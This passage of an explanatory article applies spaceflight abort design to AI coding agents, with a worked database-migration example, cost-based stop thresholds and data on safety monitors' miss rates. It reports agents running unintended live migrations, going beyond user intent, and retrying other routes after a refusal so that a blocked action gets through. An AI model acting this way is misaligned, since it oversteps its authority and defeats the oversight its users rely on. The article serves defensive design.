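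OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI had seen no serious way around the safeguards in several weeks of renewed use. The post gives no counts and no false-alarm rate, so outsiders cannot tell where the monitor's threshold lies. OpenAI says only that the first version was deliberately cautious and that it has since tuned the monitor to cut unnecessary interruptions.

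### A worked case: migrating a database

A database migration, which changes how stored data are arranged, is a good test of the method because mistakes can be permanent and agents have already made them. Anthropic's log of internal incidents includes an agent that attempted migrations on a live database when the user had not intended it to.

In an invented example, an online shop stores each customer's address as a single piece of text and asks an agent to move them into separate columns for street, town and postcode. As with a spacecraft's descent, the first step is to write down the fallback at each stage.

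| Stage | Fallback |
|---|---|
| 1. Rehearse on a copy of the database | Delete the copy |
| 2. Add empty new columns to the live database | Remove them |
| 3. Fill the new columns, 1,000 customers at a time | Finish or undo the current batch, then wait; the shop still uses the old column |
| 4. Close the shop briefly and switch its software to the new columns | Switch back and reopen |
| 5. Reopen, and record new addresses in both places for a week | Switch back |
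| 6. Delete the old column | Restore it from a backup, without any addresses changed since |

The point of no return depends on what has gone wrong, as it did for Apollo's lunar module. If the new columns contain wrong addresses, the shop can correct its records at any time before stage 6. But it starts sending parcels to those addresses in stage 5, and restoring a backup can't recover parcels already sent.

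The next step is to estimate the harm from each of the two errors, measured here in hours of staff time. The table applies the formula *p > a + C/L* to four decisions. All the figures are invented.

| Decision | Cost of a needless stop | Loss if the agent wrongly continues | Chance that stopping causes that loss | Stop if the risk is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next step of the rehearsal | 0.25 | 2.5 | 0 | 10% |
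| Next batch on the live database | 0.25 | 50 | 0 | 0.5% |
| Halfway through the switch, with the shop closed | 10 | 500 | 1% | 3% |
| Deleting the old column | 0.25 | 500 | 0 | 0.05% |

The thresholds differ by a factor of 200 within the migration, so a single setting would be badly wrong for some stages. During the rehearsal, the agent can work almost undisturbed. Before the deletion, it should wait for approval unless there is strong evidence that all is well. The switch needs its strictest check just before it begins, when waiting would lose a quarter of an hour instead of ten hours.

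The deletion can go ahead once checks have lowered the risk below the threshold. Suppose one migration in 100 damages the addresses. If an automatic check catches 83 per cent of such cases, as auto mode did with unwanted actions, and it flags nothing, the risk falls from 1 per cent to 0.17 per cent, which is still more than three times the threshold. If the agent also compares every old address with the new one, and this would reveal 95 per cent of the remaining faults, a clean result lowers the risk to 0.009 per cent, which is low enough to proceed.

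A routine approval request would reduce the risk only slightly. If the person reviewing commands catches 13.6 per cent of the dangerous ones, a 1 per cent risk falls to about 0.9 per cent. A single request that shows the number of addresses compared, the mismatches and the age of the backup should get more attention than the fiftieth request to run a command. The difference in how people treat plans and commands suggests this, but none of these studies tested such a request.

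Wu and colleagues tested a small database migration. The user asked the agent to run the command "make migrate", which also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode allowed it because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's trial run showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, so the checking model blocked the command. The agent then made a backup and ran only the migration part. On a live database with customers connected, the trial would have to run on a copy, which is what stage 1 is for.

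### When stopping does the damage

If the agent moves each address by deleting the old text and then writing the new columns, a stop condition that halts it between those steps will lose the address. Similarly, an agent that stops at stage 4 to ask a question keeps the shop closed until someone answers.

Databases offer partial protection through transactions, which are groups of changes that take effect completely or not at all. If the agent halts partway through a transaction, the database undoes the changes made so far. But some databases cannot undo changes to a table's structure this way, and undoing a very large transaction can take as long as making the changes did.

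The remedy is to give the trigger more than one response, as ESA did with its supply ship. If the agent only weakly suspects a problem, it finishes the current batch and then waits, so the stop is inhibited only for the few seconds that a batch takes. If the evidence suggests that the batch itself is doing harm, the system undoes it at once. Finishing may be the sensible rule for the switch, as it was for an Apollo crew leaving lunar orbit, unless the risk is above the higher threshold.

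A fallback also needs to deal with what the run left unfinished. When nobody is there to answer, auto mode ends the run once it reaches its limit on blocked actions. That prevents further harm, but it does not reopen a shop or finish a partial data transfer. The people who set up the run have to supply those steps, or they repeat the mistake in NEAR's script for an aborted burn.

A tested fallback for the migration would look like this:

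1. On a copy of the database, start the migration and interrupt it at a random moment.
2. Run the fallback from a separate program, without the agent's help.
3. Compare every customer and order with the original, check that the shop works, and record how long recovery took.
4. Repeat this for every stage, with extra interruptions during the switch.

The number of repeats depends on what the shop wants to show. The failure rate assumed for the switch was 1 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the fallback fails less often than that, the shop would need 299 interruptions in a row without a failure. A computer might run them in a night. The copy has to be as large and as busy as the live database, or the test will miss faults that appear only under load.

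Some experimental evidence supports keeping the fallback separate from the agent. Wu and colleagues compared Caper with a system that shows the agent its own file changes and relies on it to undo any damage. With that system, the agent undid something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, but 35.3 per cent of the runs still ended in harm, compared with 7.8 per cent with Caper. The systems differ in both who judges the changes and when, so the comparison doesn't show which difference mattered more.

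### How far the comparison with spaceflight goes

The parts of the method have unequal support when the craft is a piece of software.

| Idea from spaceflight | Evidence from agents |
|---|---|
| A stricter trigger misses fewer hazards and raises more false alarms | Measured in Anthropic's two stages |
| A better measurement can reduce both errors | Measured by Wu and colleagues on tasks they wrote |
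| A warning is useful only inside a decision window | Measured by Gulati and colleagues for missing information; inferred for hazards |
| A separate system should be able to overrule the main one | Partly measured by Wu and colleagues |
| The threshold should follow from the costs of the two errors | OpenAI reasons this way about code review; no study here compares it with other rules |
| Every stage needs a tested fallback | Inferred from NEAR, Hayabusa and the ATV |

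The method for setting limits transfers least well. Engineers could simulate thousands of normal flights of Ares I because physics determines what a normal flight looks like. An agent may repair a program and then book travel, and no set of tests covers everything users will ask. Auto mode's miss rate was 17 per cent on one set of actions and 81 per cent on another, so a limit that suits one company's work may be badly wrong for another's. A team can still measure its own false-alarm rate on a narrow, repeated job such as migrating similar databases.

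The best threshold for an agent also changes with each new model, because the share of its actions that are dangerous changes. OpenAI reported in its system card for GPT-5.6 that the model was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. For the next model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported far fewer potentially destructive actions but some concern about how well people can monitor its reasoning.

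An agent's behaviour can affect the check that monitors it, whereas a rock does not react to the sensor that scans it. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from auto mode's checking model because a persuasive one might sway the decision. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports that agents also look for another route after a refusal, which is helpful when the refusal was a false alarm and dangerous when it was right. If a check misses 17 per cent of dangerous actions and the agent tries three versions of the same one, the chance that at least one gets through is 43 per cent, assuming independent errors. This is a reason to count refusals across a session, as auto mode does, and to treat the published miss rate as applying to a single attempt.

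Pausing is much safer for an agent with a user at the keyboard than for a descending spacecraft. The user can answer in seconds, whereas Hayabusa's controllers were too far away to answer a warning in time. In that case *C* is small and the threshold should be low. But *C* can be large when an agent works overnight with nobody watching, or when a customer, a market or another program keeps acting while the agent waits. *C* therefore has to be estimated for each job, and at stage 4 of the migration it was 40 times as large as at stage 3.
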